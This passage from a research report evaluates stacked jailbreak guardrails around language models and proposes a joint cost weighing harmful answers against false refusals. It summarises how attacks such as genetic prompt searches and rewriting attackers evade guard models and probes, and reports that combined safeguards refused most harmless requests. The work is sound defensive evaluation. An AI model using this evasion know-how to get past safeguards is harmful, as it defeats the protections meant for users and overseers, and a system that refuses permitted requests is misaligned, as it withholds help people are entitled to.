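| Llama Guard | 1,108 | 70 | 136 |

Nearly all the attacks that JBShield and GradSafe blocked would have failed anyway. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, though the 2,215 attacks are not all independent. Almost half come from one collection of jailbreaks found on the internet, and many of its prompts are probably variations on the same template.

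The choice of judge does not seem to explain this either. Min and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier to decide which answers were harmful, whereas Wang, Ji and colleagues had tested the same model on the same collection with GPT-4o as the judge. In both studies, GradSafe blocked 401 of the 1,000 internet jailbreaks but prevented only one harmful answer.

A likely explanation is that an attack fails when the harmful request is still easy to recognise. Llama-3 then refuses, and a guardrail that monitors Llama-3's internal reaction also flags the request. An attack that disguises the request well enough to get an answer also produces a less suspicious reaction. Min and colleagues did not test this explanation. Not every guardrail of this type duplicates the model's refusals. Gradient Cuff, which also uses the model's gradients, cut average attack success by more than a third in tests by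 Wang, Ji and colleagues.

With stricter thresholds, JBShield and GradSafe might have stopped more of the attacks that worked. At the thresholds tested, JBShield blocked only one of 1,805 harmless prompts and GradSafe three, compared with 33 for Llama Guard.

### Filters that check the answer

Multiplying the failure rates gives the opposite error when the guardrail checks the model's answer. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the guardrail WildGuard on both the inputs and the outputs of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the same six attack families. Without a guardrail, the attacks' average success rate was 9.98%.

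| What WildGuard checks | Pass rate | Attack success rate | Predicted by multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | 39.0% | 6.25% | 3.9% |
| The answer | 94.2% | 6.43% | 9.4% |

WildGuard protected the model about equally well whether it checked prompts or answers, although it let through more than twice the share of attacks when it checked answers. Most attacks end in a refusal, which an output filter should let through. The filter blocks few attacks, but most of those it blocks had worked on the model, so its failures and the model's are negatively correlated.

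An evaluator therefore needs to know what the guardrail checks, as well as the two rates, to tell whether the product of the rates is too high or too low. Even then, the size of the error depends on the guardrail. The product was 3.5 points too low for GradSafe around Llama-3 in the same experiment and 2.4 points too low for WildGuard on prompts.

### Three ways to test safeguards together

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied the problem with more layers. They protected Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, two small open models from 2023, with seven safeguards, not all of which are guardrails in the strict sense:

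- a filter that blocks improbable text
- a filter that blocks unusual combinations of characters
- the early-layer and middle-layer probes from their threshold tests
- a guard model, which is a language model trained to classify prompts and answers
- a system prompt that encourages the model to refuse harmful requests
- an "aggregator", which makes several copies of the prompt with random typing errors, has the model answer each, and returns an answer of the more common kind, refusal or compliance

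The attack was a genetic search that surrounded a harmful request with stock sentences, kept the combinations that made the model most likely to start complying, and varied them over 30 rounds. The search accounted for whichever safeguard was in place. The researchers ran it three times on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench.

They point out that "failing on the same inputs" can refer to three different quantities.

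| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Shared vulnerable requests | Attack each safeguard separately, with prompts tailored to it, and compare which harmful requests get through |
| Shared failures on a prompt | Give every safeguard the same prompts and compare which prompts get through |
| Success against the assembled system | Attack all the safeguards at once |

The formula with ρ and the independence assumption in the t-DCF both concern failures on the same input, which is a prompt for the formula and a recording for the t-DCF. Counting the requests that can get past both safeguards does not measure how often both fail on the same prompt. An attacker might get a request for bomb-making instructions past the text filter with one prompt and past the guard model with another, even though each safeguard would have stopped the prompt that got past the other. Success against the assembled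 system is a third measure, because the attacker has to find one prompt that gets past every safeguard, and some safeguards change what the later ones receive.

### How much does an attack agree with itself?

When the researchers attacked each safeguard on Vicuna separately, the safeguards seemed to share weaknesses. Correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, excluding the guard model, which blocked nearly everything.

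As a control, Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the attack several times on Vicuna with no safeguards. It succeeded on about 74% of requests, mostly the same ones each time, and the correlation between two runs averaged 0.620. The highest correlation between safeguards is only 0.026 above that average, which is less than the 0.094 by which the correlation varied between pairs of control runs.

The agreement arises mainly because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded on the unprotected model reduced the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171. The safeguards may still share some weaknesses, but this experiment can't distinguish those from the attack repeatedly finding the same easy requests.

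The control needs several runs and an attack that often works. On Llama-2, the attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests, and the correlation between runs ranged from 0.171 to 0.504. Stopping after two runs would have confirmed the Vicuna result, because no pair of safeguards had exceeded the control by then. The third run lowered the control's average so much that eight pairs exceeded it.

### The same prompts for every safeguard

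To measure the second quantity, the researchers collected 800 prompts, 100 from the search against each safeguard and 100 from the search against the unprotected model. They then gave all 800 to every safeguard and to the unprotected model.

On Vicuna, neither the improbable-text filter nor the early-layer probe blocked a single prompt. The results with each were therefore identical to the unprotected model's, and the correlation between them was exactly 1. This correlation is not evidence that the two safeguards have the same blind spots. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always including the unprotected model in such a comparison, because a correlation near 1 with it means that a safeguard hardly changes the outcome.

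That comparison was most useful on Llama-2:

| Safeguard on Llama-2 | Prompts blocked, out of 800 | Correlation with the unprotected model |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer probe | 514 | 0.965 |
| Unusual-character filter | 295 | 0.520 |

The probe blocked 64% of the attacks but prevented almost no harm, because Llama-2 would have refused those prompts anyway. The character filter blocked far fewer, but many of the attacks it blocked would have worked, so a buyer choosing by pass rate would wrongly pick the probe.

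This fits the explanation suggested above for JBShield and GradSafe. The probe reads the model's own activations and duplicates its refusals, whereas the character filter does not use the model. But the evidence is limited because it comes from a single run, and the character filter blocked only seven of the 800 prompts collected on Vicuna.

### Attacking the assembled system

Next, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked several combinations of safeguards directly. They compared the results with an estimate from the separate tests, which counts a request as successful only if the attack had beaten each safeguard in the combination when that safeguard was tested alone. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna.

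| Safeguards | Estimated from separate tests | Measured | Best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| Both probes | 67% | 74.7% | 72.7% |
| Character filter and aggregator | 59% | 65.7% | 64.7% |

The attack succeeded more often than estimated against every combination. With all seven safeguards, the difference is too small to be meaningful because the guard model stops almost everything. No tested pair was safer than its better member alone. On Llama-2, the six safeguards let through 6.3%, compared with an estimate of 1.3%. The system prompt alone let through slightly less, at 5.3%.

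Simply multiplying the six success rates on Vicuna would have been much further off, giving about 14% against a measured 57.3%. Each of those rates already includes the model's own refusals, so multiplying them counts the refusals six times. An evaluator who wants to multiply should use the guardrails' pass rates and include the model's success rate only once.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between estimate and measurement to interactions among the safeguards. Their control suggests a simpler cause, at least for the pairs. If two runs on the unprotected model each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, then by the formula both succeed on only about 67%. That is a 7-point drop with no safeguards involved, and the gaps for the four pairs were between 6.7 and 8.7 points. Each separate search adds a chance that the attack fails through bad luck, and that failure is counted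 in the estimate as an effect of the safeguards.

The practical warning is the same in either case. Combining separate tests made the system look safer than it was.

The success rates are probably a little low. One of the researchers labelled 618 answers, most of them hard to judge, without seeing the automatic labels. The researcher judged 494 of them harmful, compared with 402 for the automatic graders. Using the human labels instead raised attack success by up to six points per safeguard but did not change the conclusion about correlations.

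### False refusals

Combining the results of separate tests also understated the number of false refusals. Luck in the attacker's search can't explain this, because nobody optimised the harmless prompts. The researchers used the same harmless prompts from JailbreakBench and OR-Bench as in their threshold tests, and counted a refusal whether it came from a filter or the model.

| Vicuna with | JailbreakBench harmless requests refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
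|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 8% | 16% |
| All seven, estimated from separate tests | 60% | 90% |
| All seven, measured | 83% | 99.5% |

The assembled system refused every JailbreakBench request that any single safeguard had refused, plus 23 that none had refused alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these 23 refusals to the combined effect of the two safeguards that change what the model reads. The system prompt makes Vicuna more cautious, and the aggregator gives it prompts full of typing errors.

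The system's attack success rate was only 2.3%, but it refused 83% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which would make it useless for many purposes. It would refuse a smaller share of ordinary requests. The comparison on Llama-2 was uninformative because the unprotected model already refused half of the harmless JailbreakBench requests and the assembled system refused all of them.

### One guard model, two attacks

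The guard model cut attack success on Vicuna from 74% to 3%, so it seems to be the only safeguard worth keeping. To test whether this holds for another kind of attack, Alotaibi and Ahmed replaced the genetic search with a language model that reads the target's reply and rewrites its own prompt. The language model tried a median of 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search.

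| Vicuna with | Genetic search succeeds | Language-model attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

The language-model attacker was much less successful than the genetic search against the unprotected model, as expected from its fewer attempts, but six times as successful against the guard model. The genetic search leaves the harmful request intact and adds stock sentences, which the guard model flags as a jailbreak, while the language-model attacker rewrites the request until it looks harmless.

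Alotaibi and Ahmed note that the guard model still defeated 81% of the second attack's attempts. However, 78% of the attack's attempts failed with no safeguard at all, which suggests that the language model's own refusals account for most of the 81%. The attacker searched separately in each condition, so the fall in the attack's success rate from 22% to 19% does not measure how many successful prompts the guard model would have blocked.

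The guard model and Vicuna rarely failed on the same requests under the genetic search, but often did under the other attack. So we can't assume that even a carefully measured correlation will hold under a different attack. Both models are small and old, and Alotaibi and Ahmed did not test multi-turn attacks or commercial systems.

### When can the rates be multiplied?

Multiplying the layers' failure rates does sometimes work. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks on the actions that AI agents propose, such as deleting a database. One layer was a set of 174 rules that search the action's text for dangerous patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. The test included 560 actions that should have been blocked.

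| Two layers | Each misses | Predicted joint misses | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

The rules and the judge work differently, and their errors were nearly independent. The two judges missed many of the same actions. Yang could not determine how much of this overlap arose because the judges reason alike and how much because some actions are hard for any judge. Estimates of the share due to difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%.

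Using different methods does not guarantee that checks fail independently, though. On a set of actions from outside the project, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous ones, and the results for rules and judges were about midway between independence and complete overlap. No attacker in this study adapted to the checks.

Improving one layer may also do nothing for the whole system. Yang found that adding rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting actions referred to a human as misses. But the new rules caught nothing that had got past any combination of three judges.

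Multiplying the two components' error rates therefore gives an acceptable rough estimate when the attacks are fixed, the rates are multiplied within each attack family, and a sample run through both components confirms that their failures are nearly independent. The speech community's tests may often meet these conditions, because comparing voices and looking for signs of synthesis are different tasks. Kinnunen and colleagues left the question of independence for later work. The a-DCF doesn't require independence, because it is calculated from the complete system's decisions.

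With a language model, researchers often don't need to multiply the two failure rates to estimate how many attacks beat both the filter and the model. An input filter that either blocks a prompt or forwards it unchanged does not affect the model's answer, so researchers can run the two separately on the same prompts, record the result for each prompt, and count the attacks that beat both, as Min and colleagues did. If a paper gives only the two overall rates, the lower one is an upper limit on the share of those prompts that beat both. For JBShield, that limit was 11.0%, equal to the measured rate.

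The evaluator has to test the complete system, not just the guardrail and the model separately, when the guardrail changes the prompt or the way the model answers, or when attackers can search for prompts that beat the complete system. These tests should include both attacks and harmless requests. With Vicuna, the complete system refused 23 harmless requests that neither part refused on its own, and no calculation from the separate results could have identified them.

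## What would a joint cost for a guarded language model look like?

Nobody appears to have published a t-DCF or an a-DCF for a language model and its guardrail, so the joint cost below is adapted from the a-DCF for this report. Speech researchers calculate the a-DCF from a complete system's final decisions on three kinds of caller, which are replaced here with three kinds of prompt.

### The nearest published scores

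Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, comes closest. A program searched for the best combination of safety instructions and content filter around the model Mistral-7B-Instruct, and ranked the combinations by

0.4 · malware success + 0.4 · jailbreak success + 0.1 · errors on benign prompts + 0.1 · delay

where lower is better. Abdulkadir describes the weights as hand-picked. They contain an assumption about harm that the formula does not reveal. If one prompt in a thousand is a jailbreak, giving jailbreak success four times the weight of benign errors means that one successful jailbreak is as bad as about 4,000 errors on benign prompts.

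The score also does not penalise refusals. Its third term counts how often a classifier labels the response to a benign prompt as harmful, so a system that refused every prompt could do very well.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that avoids this problem by averaging two rates, the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers. The average gives more weight to refusals because the index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns. This weighting is based on the gravity of the harm and ignores how often people make such requests. The index also compares different kinds of system, because Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, including any safeguards there, but runs open-weight models without safety classifiers.

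### From callers to prompts

| Speaker verification | Language model | Correct outcome | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: the account holder | Benign request | A normal answer | A refusal |
| Nontarget: a casual impostor | Plainly harmful request | No harmful answer | A harmful answer |
| Spoof: a fake of the account holder | Jailbreak | No harmful answer | A harmful answer |

The cost per prompt is then

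cost = π_benign · C_refusal · (share of benign requests refused)
 + π_plain · C_harm · (share of plainly harmful requests answered)
 + π_jailbreak · C_harm · (share of jailbreaks that get a harmful answer)

Each π is the asserted prior for that kind of prompt, and each C is the cost of one mistake.

The t-DCF would be a worse starting point than the a-DCF because it assumes that the detector rejects casual impostors as often as customers, since both are real people speaking. In the middle row of the table, the counterparts of casual impostors are plainly harmful requests, which a guardrail is meant to stop and blocks far more often than benign ones. A t-DCF for guardrails would need an extra error rate for these requests, whereas the a-DCF works unchanged.

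The a-DCF also removes the need to calculate the system's error rates from those of its parts. Multiplying the attack success rates of the six safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed placed around Vicuna gives only a quarter of the measured rate. Treating the same safeguards' false refusals as independent gives a refusal rate of 74% on harmless JailbreakBench requests, fairly close to the measured 82%. Nobody could have predicted from the separate rates that assuming independence would fail for attacks but roughly work for refusals.

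A component may flag a request without refusing it. In one version of Anthropic's system, a first classifier that uses little compute sends about 10% of traffic to a more accurate one, which Cunningham and colleagues had set to flag only 0.1% of WildChat when used by itself. An evaluator who tested the first classifier alone might record a false rejection rate near 10%, although hardly any of those users would get a refusal.

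### A worked example

Suppose that 98.9% of prompts are benign, 1% are plainly harmful and 0.1% are jailbreaks. Refusing a benign prompt has a cost of 1, and giving a harmful answer has a cost of 100. Without a guardrail, the model refuses 2% of benign prompts and answers 3% of plainly harmful ones and 11% of jailbreaks. With a guardrail, it answers only 0.5% of plainly harmful prompts and 7.1% of jailbreaks. Min and colleagues measured the 11% and 7.1% rates for Llama-3 without and with Llama Guard. The other figures are invented.

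The guardrail also blocks some benign requests that the model would have answered. The table gives the results for a million prompts if it blocks 1% of them and if it blocks 3%.

| | No guardrail | Blocks 1% | Blocks 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign requests refused, of 989,000 | 19,780 | 29,472 | 48,857 |
| Plainly harmful requests answered, of 10,000 | 300 | 50 | 50 |
| Jailbreaks answered, of 1,000 | 110 | 71 | 71 |
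| Cost per prompt | 0.0608 | 0.0416 | 0.0610 |

With a 1% false-positive rate, the guardrail cuts the joint cost by almost a third. It prevents 289 harmful answers, which count as much as 28,900 refusals, and causes about 9,700 extra refusals. With a 3% rate, it causes about 29,100 extra refusals, which makes the joint cost very slightly higher than that of the model alone.

Only benign requests that the model would have answered count towards the 1% or 3%, because blocking a request that the model would have refused anyway makes no difference to the user. In the experiment by Min and colleagues, Llama Guard blocked 1.4% of general instructions and 2.2% of OR-Bench prompts, both below the break-even point of 2.98%. The relevant rates could be lower still, because those counts may include prompts that Llama-3 would have refused.

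Of the 289 harmful answers the guardrail prevents, 250 are replies to plainly harmful requests, not jailbreaks. If the model already refused all of those requests, the guardrail would prevent only 39 harmful answers. Preventing 39 is worth 3,900 refusals, which would not justify the 9,700 extra refusals the guardrail causes.

These priors therefore make the cost a poor test of jailbreak detection. Plainly harmful requests carry 91% of the weight on harmful answers. A guardrail that stopped every jailbreak, including those from families missing from its training data, would lower the cost by only another 0.0071. An organiser comparing jailbreak defences could make jailbreaks the more common kind, as ASVspoof 5 does with spoofs, but the cost would no longer describe ordinary traffic.

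The average also combines very different results for different attacks. Llama Guard reduced the success rate of GCG, which adds a computed string of characters to the request, from 13% to 2%. The rate for the multi-turn attack ActorAttack fell only from 16.3% to 16.2%. If every attacker used ActorAttack, the guardrail would prevent one successful jailbreak per million prompts in the example, compared with 110 if they all used GCG.

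### When the verdict changes

The next table keeps the same error rates and varies how many harmful prompts arrive.

| Plainly harmful, per million | Jailbreaks, per million | No guardrail | Blocks 1% | Blocks 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.0241 | 0.0310 | 0.0506 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.0608 | 0.0416 | 0.0610 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.1596 | 0.1052 | 0.1244 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.4278 | 0.1475 | 0.1650 |

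If harmful prompts of both kinds are a tenth as common, even the guardrail that blocks 1% does more harm than good. Its benefits and harms are equal when about one prompt in 270 is harmful. If jailbreaks alone are ten times as common, both versions of the guardrail are worth having.

The cost of a harmful answer matters just as much. At the original priors, the guardrail that blocks 1% causes about 34 extra refusals for each harmful answer it prevents, so it is worth having only if a harmful answer is at least 34 times as bad as a refusal. For the guardrail that blocks 3%, the figure is just over 100. To use this result, operators only have to decide whether they would accept 34 refusals to prevent one harmful answer, rather than assign an exact cost to harm.

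### How common are harmful prompts?

Published figures allow a rough estimate of the share of chatbot requests that are plainly harmful. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies models' failure rates on a benchmark by the frequency of each kind of harmful request in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot exchanges. Working backwards from its results gives shares of about 5.9% for sexual content, 0.8% for violence and extremism, 0.14% for hate and toxicity, and 0.05% for self-harm. The total is nearly 7% if the categories do not overlap.

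*Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, cites measurements of guardrails on real user traffic in Polish. Bielik Guard flagged 2.83% of inputs, and 77.7% of its flags were correct. If both figures come from the same traffic, at least 2.2% of inputs were harmful by Bielik Guard's definition, and it wrongly flagged about another 0.6%. Only 11.4% of the flags from Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a broader guardrail, were correct, though some of the others may be correct under its own rules, which cover more subjects.

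Both estimates are higher than the 1% in the example, but they include many requests that an operator might not consider a hundred times worse than a refusal. They also classify requests by subject and don't count jailbreaks separately. Counting jailbreaks in real traffic is as hard as counting spoofed calls to a bank.

Test sets don't help in choosing priors. In one of the sets that *Baszta* uses, 43.7% of the examples are harmful, and in another all of them are, because their makers wanted plenty of harmful examples. A guardrail that flags a lot can look good on such data even if most of its flags would be wrong in use.

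Researchers can at least report results for several assumptions. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) calculates a detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, when attacks make up 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of inputs:

precision = π · (share of attacks flagged) / [π · (share of attacks flagged) + (1 − π) · (share of harmless inputs flagged)]

In the tests by Min and colleagues, Llama Guard blocked 61.3% of attacks, averaged across attack families, and 1.83% of harmless prompts. Its precision would be 79% if one in ten prompts were a jailbreak and the rest were harmless, 25% if one in a hundred were a jailbreak, and 3% if one in a thousand were. The lowest jailbreak share in *What Standard Evaluations Hide* is still ten times the share in the worked example.

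The formula and any recalculation of the joint cost with different priors both assume that attacks become more or less common without changing in kind. If jailbreaks become more common because someone found a new method, the old success rate no longer applies.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) also recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of attack frequencies, because the true frequency is rarely known exactly. In its example, a defence stops 90% of attacks and lets through 99.9% of benign interactions. With one attack per thousand interactions, more than half of its interventions would still be mistakes. The paper suggests making separate estimates for different kinds of request and limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of the traffic.

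### How common are false refusals?

Companies can measure refusals on their own traffic more easily than they can measure attacks. Anthropic's first classifiers added 3,800 refusals per million conversations, and the newer system flags about 500. If one harmful answer counts as much as 100 refusals, the first system would have to prevent 38 harmful answers per million conversations to justify its refusals, and the newer one about five.

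In those numbers, every flag counts as a mistake, although some presumably caught real attempts to get help with weapons. A flag rate is therefore an upper limit on the guardrail's false refusals, and it doesn't include benign requests that the model itself refuses. Cunningham and colleagues measured the lower rate by running the classifiers on live traffic without acting on their decisions.

The rate also depends on how many subjects the guardrail covers. Both of those systems cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it said that the model's safeguards, which also cover cybersecurity, were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It had tuned them conservatively and expected them to catch some harmless requests.

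OR-Bench measures false refusals on deliberately difficult benign requests, so combining its rate with the prior for benign requests in ordinary traffic would overstate the guarded model's joint cost. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests adjusting results from such difficult examples before applying them to a real service.

### What does one refusal cost?

Some blocked requests still get an answer. When Fable 5's safeguards are triggered, Anthropic has an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead, so a user with a benign request may lose very little. Suppose that a reply from the older model has a fifth of the cost of a refusal and that harmful requests are handled no worse. The guardrail that blocks 3% of benign requests would then have a total cost of 0.0377 instead of 0.0610, and it could block up to 15% of them before it stopped being worthwhile.

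But the older model also receives the harmful requests, so an evaluator can't count a request as stopped just because the guardrail flagged it. The evaluator also has to judge the older model's answer.

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, define a more general measure of what users lose. They score the usefulness of each answer before and after filtering and average the difference. This would count a vague or shortened answer as a partial loss. The researchers, who work for a company that sells guardrails, keep this measure separate from false rejections and from the delay the guardrail adds. An operator could convert all three into an equivalent number of refusals, but would have to decide how many seconds of delay are as bad as one refusal.

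A company's decisions can also show roughly how it weighs harmful answers against refusals. Anthropic explains that it began with a very broad biology classifier for Fable 5 so that it could release the model, rather than withhold it, while refining the safeguards. Withholding a model has the same effect on users as refusing every prompt, which costs 0.989 in the worked example. Suppose that a broad guardrail blocks 20% of the benign requests the model would answer but is otherwise as effective as the one in the example. Releasing the model with this guardrail has the lowest cost if a harmful answer costs as much as about 670 to 6,400 refusals. Below that range, releasing the model without a guardrail is better, and above it, withholding the model is better.

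### What does one harmful answer cost?

A fake voice that gets into a bank account has succeeded, however natural it sounds, whereas a harmful answer can be vague, partly wrong or good enough to use. Most tests don't measure these differences. Of the 210 safety benchmarks surveyed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of answers that pass or fail.

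*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) instead has a reasoning model grade answers as negligible, low, moderate or high in harm. The paper describes a way of training models to give as much safe help as possible rather than choose between full compliance and refusal. On malicious prompts, this training mainly replaced high-harm answers with low-harm ones. A pass-or-fail test that counted both as harmful would not show this improvement.

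The joint cost can use such grades by giving each level its own cost. Suppose that low, moderate and high harm cost 10, 100 and 1,000. A model that gives moderately harmful answers to 4% of jailbreaks has an average cost of 4 per jailbreak. A model that gives low-harm answers to 3.6% and high-harm answers to 0.4% has an average cost of 4.36, although both have an attack success rate of 4%.

Those costs are hard to assign because the scale mixes severity with likelihood. An answer can receive the top grade because the worst outcome would be very serious or because a moderate harm is very likely, so two answers with the same grade may have very different expected harms.

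A jailbreak can make a model's answers less accurate, so a successful one might be less useful to an attacker than a direct answer. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that scatter a request over a long text and make the model disguise its answer. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without the attacks, 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. However, someone who takes the trouble to write a jailbreak may be more likely to use the answer. The formula assigns the same harm cost to jailbreaks and plainly harmful requests, but an operator could give them separate costs.

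Differences between subjects are harder to handle than differences between answers. In the figures from *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, GPT-4 Turbo failed to refuse 35% of requests for sexual content and 32% of those involving violence or extremism. When these rates are weighted by how often such requests appear in WildChat, the failures make up 2.1% and 0.25% of all exchanges. If every harmful answer had the same cost, sexual content would dominate the result, and weapons would hardly count because so few people ask about them.

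A very high cost for a rare subject can have the opposite effect. Suppose that one jailbreak in a thousand asks for help with a biological weapon, and that a useful answer is as bad as a million refusals. Such requests make up only one prompt in a million, but at a success rate of 11% they add 0.11 to the cost, nearly twice the total for the unguarded model in the worked example. Reducing the rate to 7.1% would save 0.039, about four times the cost of blocking 1% of benign requests. The decision about the whole guardrail would then depend on how common these requests are and how bad a useful answer is, and nobody can measure either well.

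Calculating a separate cost for each subject where the operator can set a separate threshold makes more sense. The operator can then weigh the benefits of a strict biology guardrail against refusals of biology questions, without the system's handling of insults affecting the result. Published defences seldom base their thresholds on such costs. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) surveyed defences for systems that look up documents before answering, which an attacker can manipulate by planting false documents. None set its threshold according to the harm a mistake would cause. They used fixed values, limits based on the scores of clean documents, or rules without a threshold.

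### Mistakes by the judge

The joint cost also depends on the judge that labels the answers, and at low error rates the judge's mistakes can swamp the result.

Suppose a judge wrongly labels 1% of refusals as harmful answers. In the worked example, the unguarded model refuses 9,700 of the 10,000 plainly harmful requests, so the judge counts about 97 of these refusals as harmful answers, on top of the 300 real ones. A judge could easily make this mistake, since one of the classifiers tested by Wan and colleagues often flagged refusals that named the weapon in question.

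The mistake also favours the guardrail. A guardrail usually returns a fixed message, which the judge is unlikely to misread. If the guardrail blocks 90% of the requests that the model would have refused, about 87 of the 97 imaginary harmful answers disappear. The guardrail then gets credit equivalent to 8,700 refusals, nearly offsetting the 9,700 it causes, although blocking those requests prevented no harm. Checking a sample of the unguarded model's refusals by hand would reveal the mistake.

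Abdulkadir used the same classifier to filter answers and to judge the results, and warns that the filter and the measurements therefore share its blind spots. The classifier also labelled 90% of the jailbreaks successful, even though the filter had replaced the answer with a standard refusal whenever the classifier rated an exchange at least 50% likely to be harmful. This is possibly because the classifier scores the prompt together with the answer and labels the exchange harmful even when the answer is a refusal.

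Judges sometimes return no verdict. This happened with 118 of the 2,646 answers from Alotaibi and Ahmed's combined safeguards, so they sent those answers to a second grader, which found 88 harmful. Counting the missing verdicts as safe would have made the system look safer than it was.

The result also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of incidents by multiplying a model's failure rate by the number of queries it will receive. It does this for three definitions of failure, first counting only harmful answers, then adding other answers that fail to refuse, then adding gibberish. An operator can use any of these definitions in the joint cost, but a cost of 100 that is reasonable for a harmful answer would be far too high for gibberish.

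### Output filters and long conversations

An output filter reads something that the model has just written, so its error rate depends on the model. Kuamr and colleagues define residual risk as the probability that a guardrail accepts an answer, given that the answer is harmful. That measures the guardrail alone, because it leaves out how often the model writes harmful answers. The missing step is a multiplication:

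share of jailbreaks that succeed = (share to which the model gives a harmful answer) · (share of those harmful answers that the filter accepts)

If the model gives harmful answers to 11% of jailbreaks and the filter accepts 64.5% of those answers, 7.1% of the jailbreaks succeed. This product is exact, without assuming independence, because the evaluator measures the filter on the harmful answers the model gave. That would no longer hold if the evaluator used harmful answers from another model. The calculation also fails if the system has the model retry after a blocked answer, and the evaluator then has to test the complete system.

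A phone call to a bank is a natural unit for one trial, but a chatbot conversation may contain dozens of messages, so a trial could be one message or the whole conversation. If a guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of messages, and its mistakes are independent, it will interrupt almost 10% of ten-message conversations. A rate per message is therefore not comparable with a rate per session, such as the one for Fable 5.

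Attacks like ActorAttack are spread over a whole conversation, and no single message has to look harmful. Counting each message as a trial would split one attack into several prompts that mostly look harmless. The simplest solution is to count conversations instead, for both priors and errors. A conversation with a benign user then fails if the system refuses anything it should have answered, and a conversation with an attacker fails if any answer is harmful. However, one refusal in a long conversation then counts as much as refusing everything, unless the operator gives it less weight.

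### One cost or a trade-off curve?

A trade-off curve plots harmful answers against refused benign requests as the guardrail's threshold changes, and it requires no priors or costs. A guarded language model needs two such curves, one for plainly harmful requests and one for jailbreaks, and both should use the whole system's final outcomes.

Curves are enough to choose between two guardrails when one is better on both curves at every threshold. Usually neither is, and the operator needs the priors and costs to decide how much more of one error to accept for less of another. In the worked example, a rise of one percentage point in benign refusals adds about as much to the joint cost as a rise of ten points in jailbreak success, or of one point in plainly harmful requests answered.

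The next table shows how the best threshold depends on the cost of a harmful answer. It uses the priors from the worked example and invented error rates for the lenient and strict thresholds. The lowest cost in each column is in bold.

| Threshold | Benign blocked | Plainly harmful answered | Jailbreaks answered | Harm costs 10 | Harm costs 100 | Harm costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 0% | 3% | 11% | 0.0239 | 0.0608 | 0.4298 |
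| Lenient | 0.1% | 1.5% | 9.5% | **0.0232** | 0.0452 | 0.2657 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.5% | 7.1% | 0.0307 | **0.0416** | 0.1505 |
| Strict | 3% | 0.2% | 5% | 0.0496 | 0.0559 | **0.1189** |

Each threshold is the best choice for some operator. An operator who saw only the middle column would choose the middle threshold, whether harmful answers did little damage on their service or a great deal. Waibl and colleagues are right to object when researchers publish only a combined score.

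With the three error rates at each threshold, a reader can quickly recalculate the joint cost for other priors and costs. The curves contain the same rates, but they do not show whether the guardrail is worth having. At a harm cost of 10, the middle and strict thresholds stop far more harmful answers than the unguarded model, but both make the service worse overall.

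## What do unseen attacks fail to test when attackers adapt?

The error rates in a joint cost come from attacks chosen before the test. A real attacker can study the system and keep only the attacks that work.

Testing a detector on attacks missing from its training data shows how well it handles new attacks, but reveals much less about how well it handles attacks tuned against it, which researchers call adaptive. A fraudster who downloads the latest speech synthesiser may produce fakes that are new to a bank's detector but were not designed to evade it. An adaptive attacker might try fakes on the bank's own detector and adjust the synthesiser until they pass.

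### How close do existing tests come?

ASVspoof 5 lies between these two cases. Its attack builders could practise on stand-ins that closely resembled the organisers' systems. Besides the near copies of the baseline detectors, Wang and colleagues provided a stand-in verifier. It represented voices with ECAPA-TDNN, the same type of network as in the verifier they used for scoring.

The builders made their attacks before the entrants submitted their scores, so they could not practise on the entrants' detectors. During the competition, only the entrants received feedback. A bank, by contrast, installs its detector first, and attackers can then probe it for as long as they like.

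Some guardrail tests include attacks that adapt. Wang, Ji and colleagues group their nine jailbreak methods by how much each adapts to its target. Three use the same prompts against every system, and three tailor the prompts to the language model but not to the guardrail. The other three, TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming, adapt their prompts during the attack, so each guardrail faces different ones.

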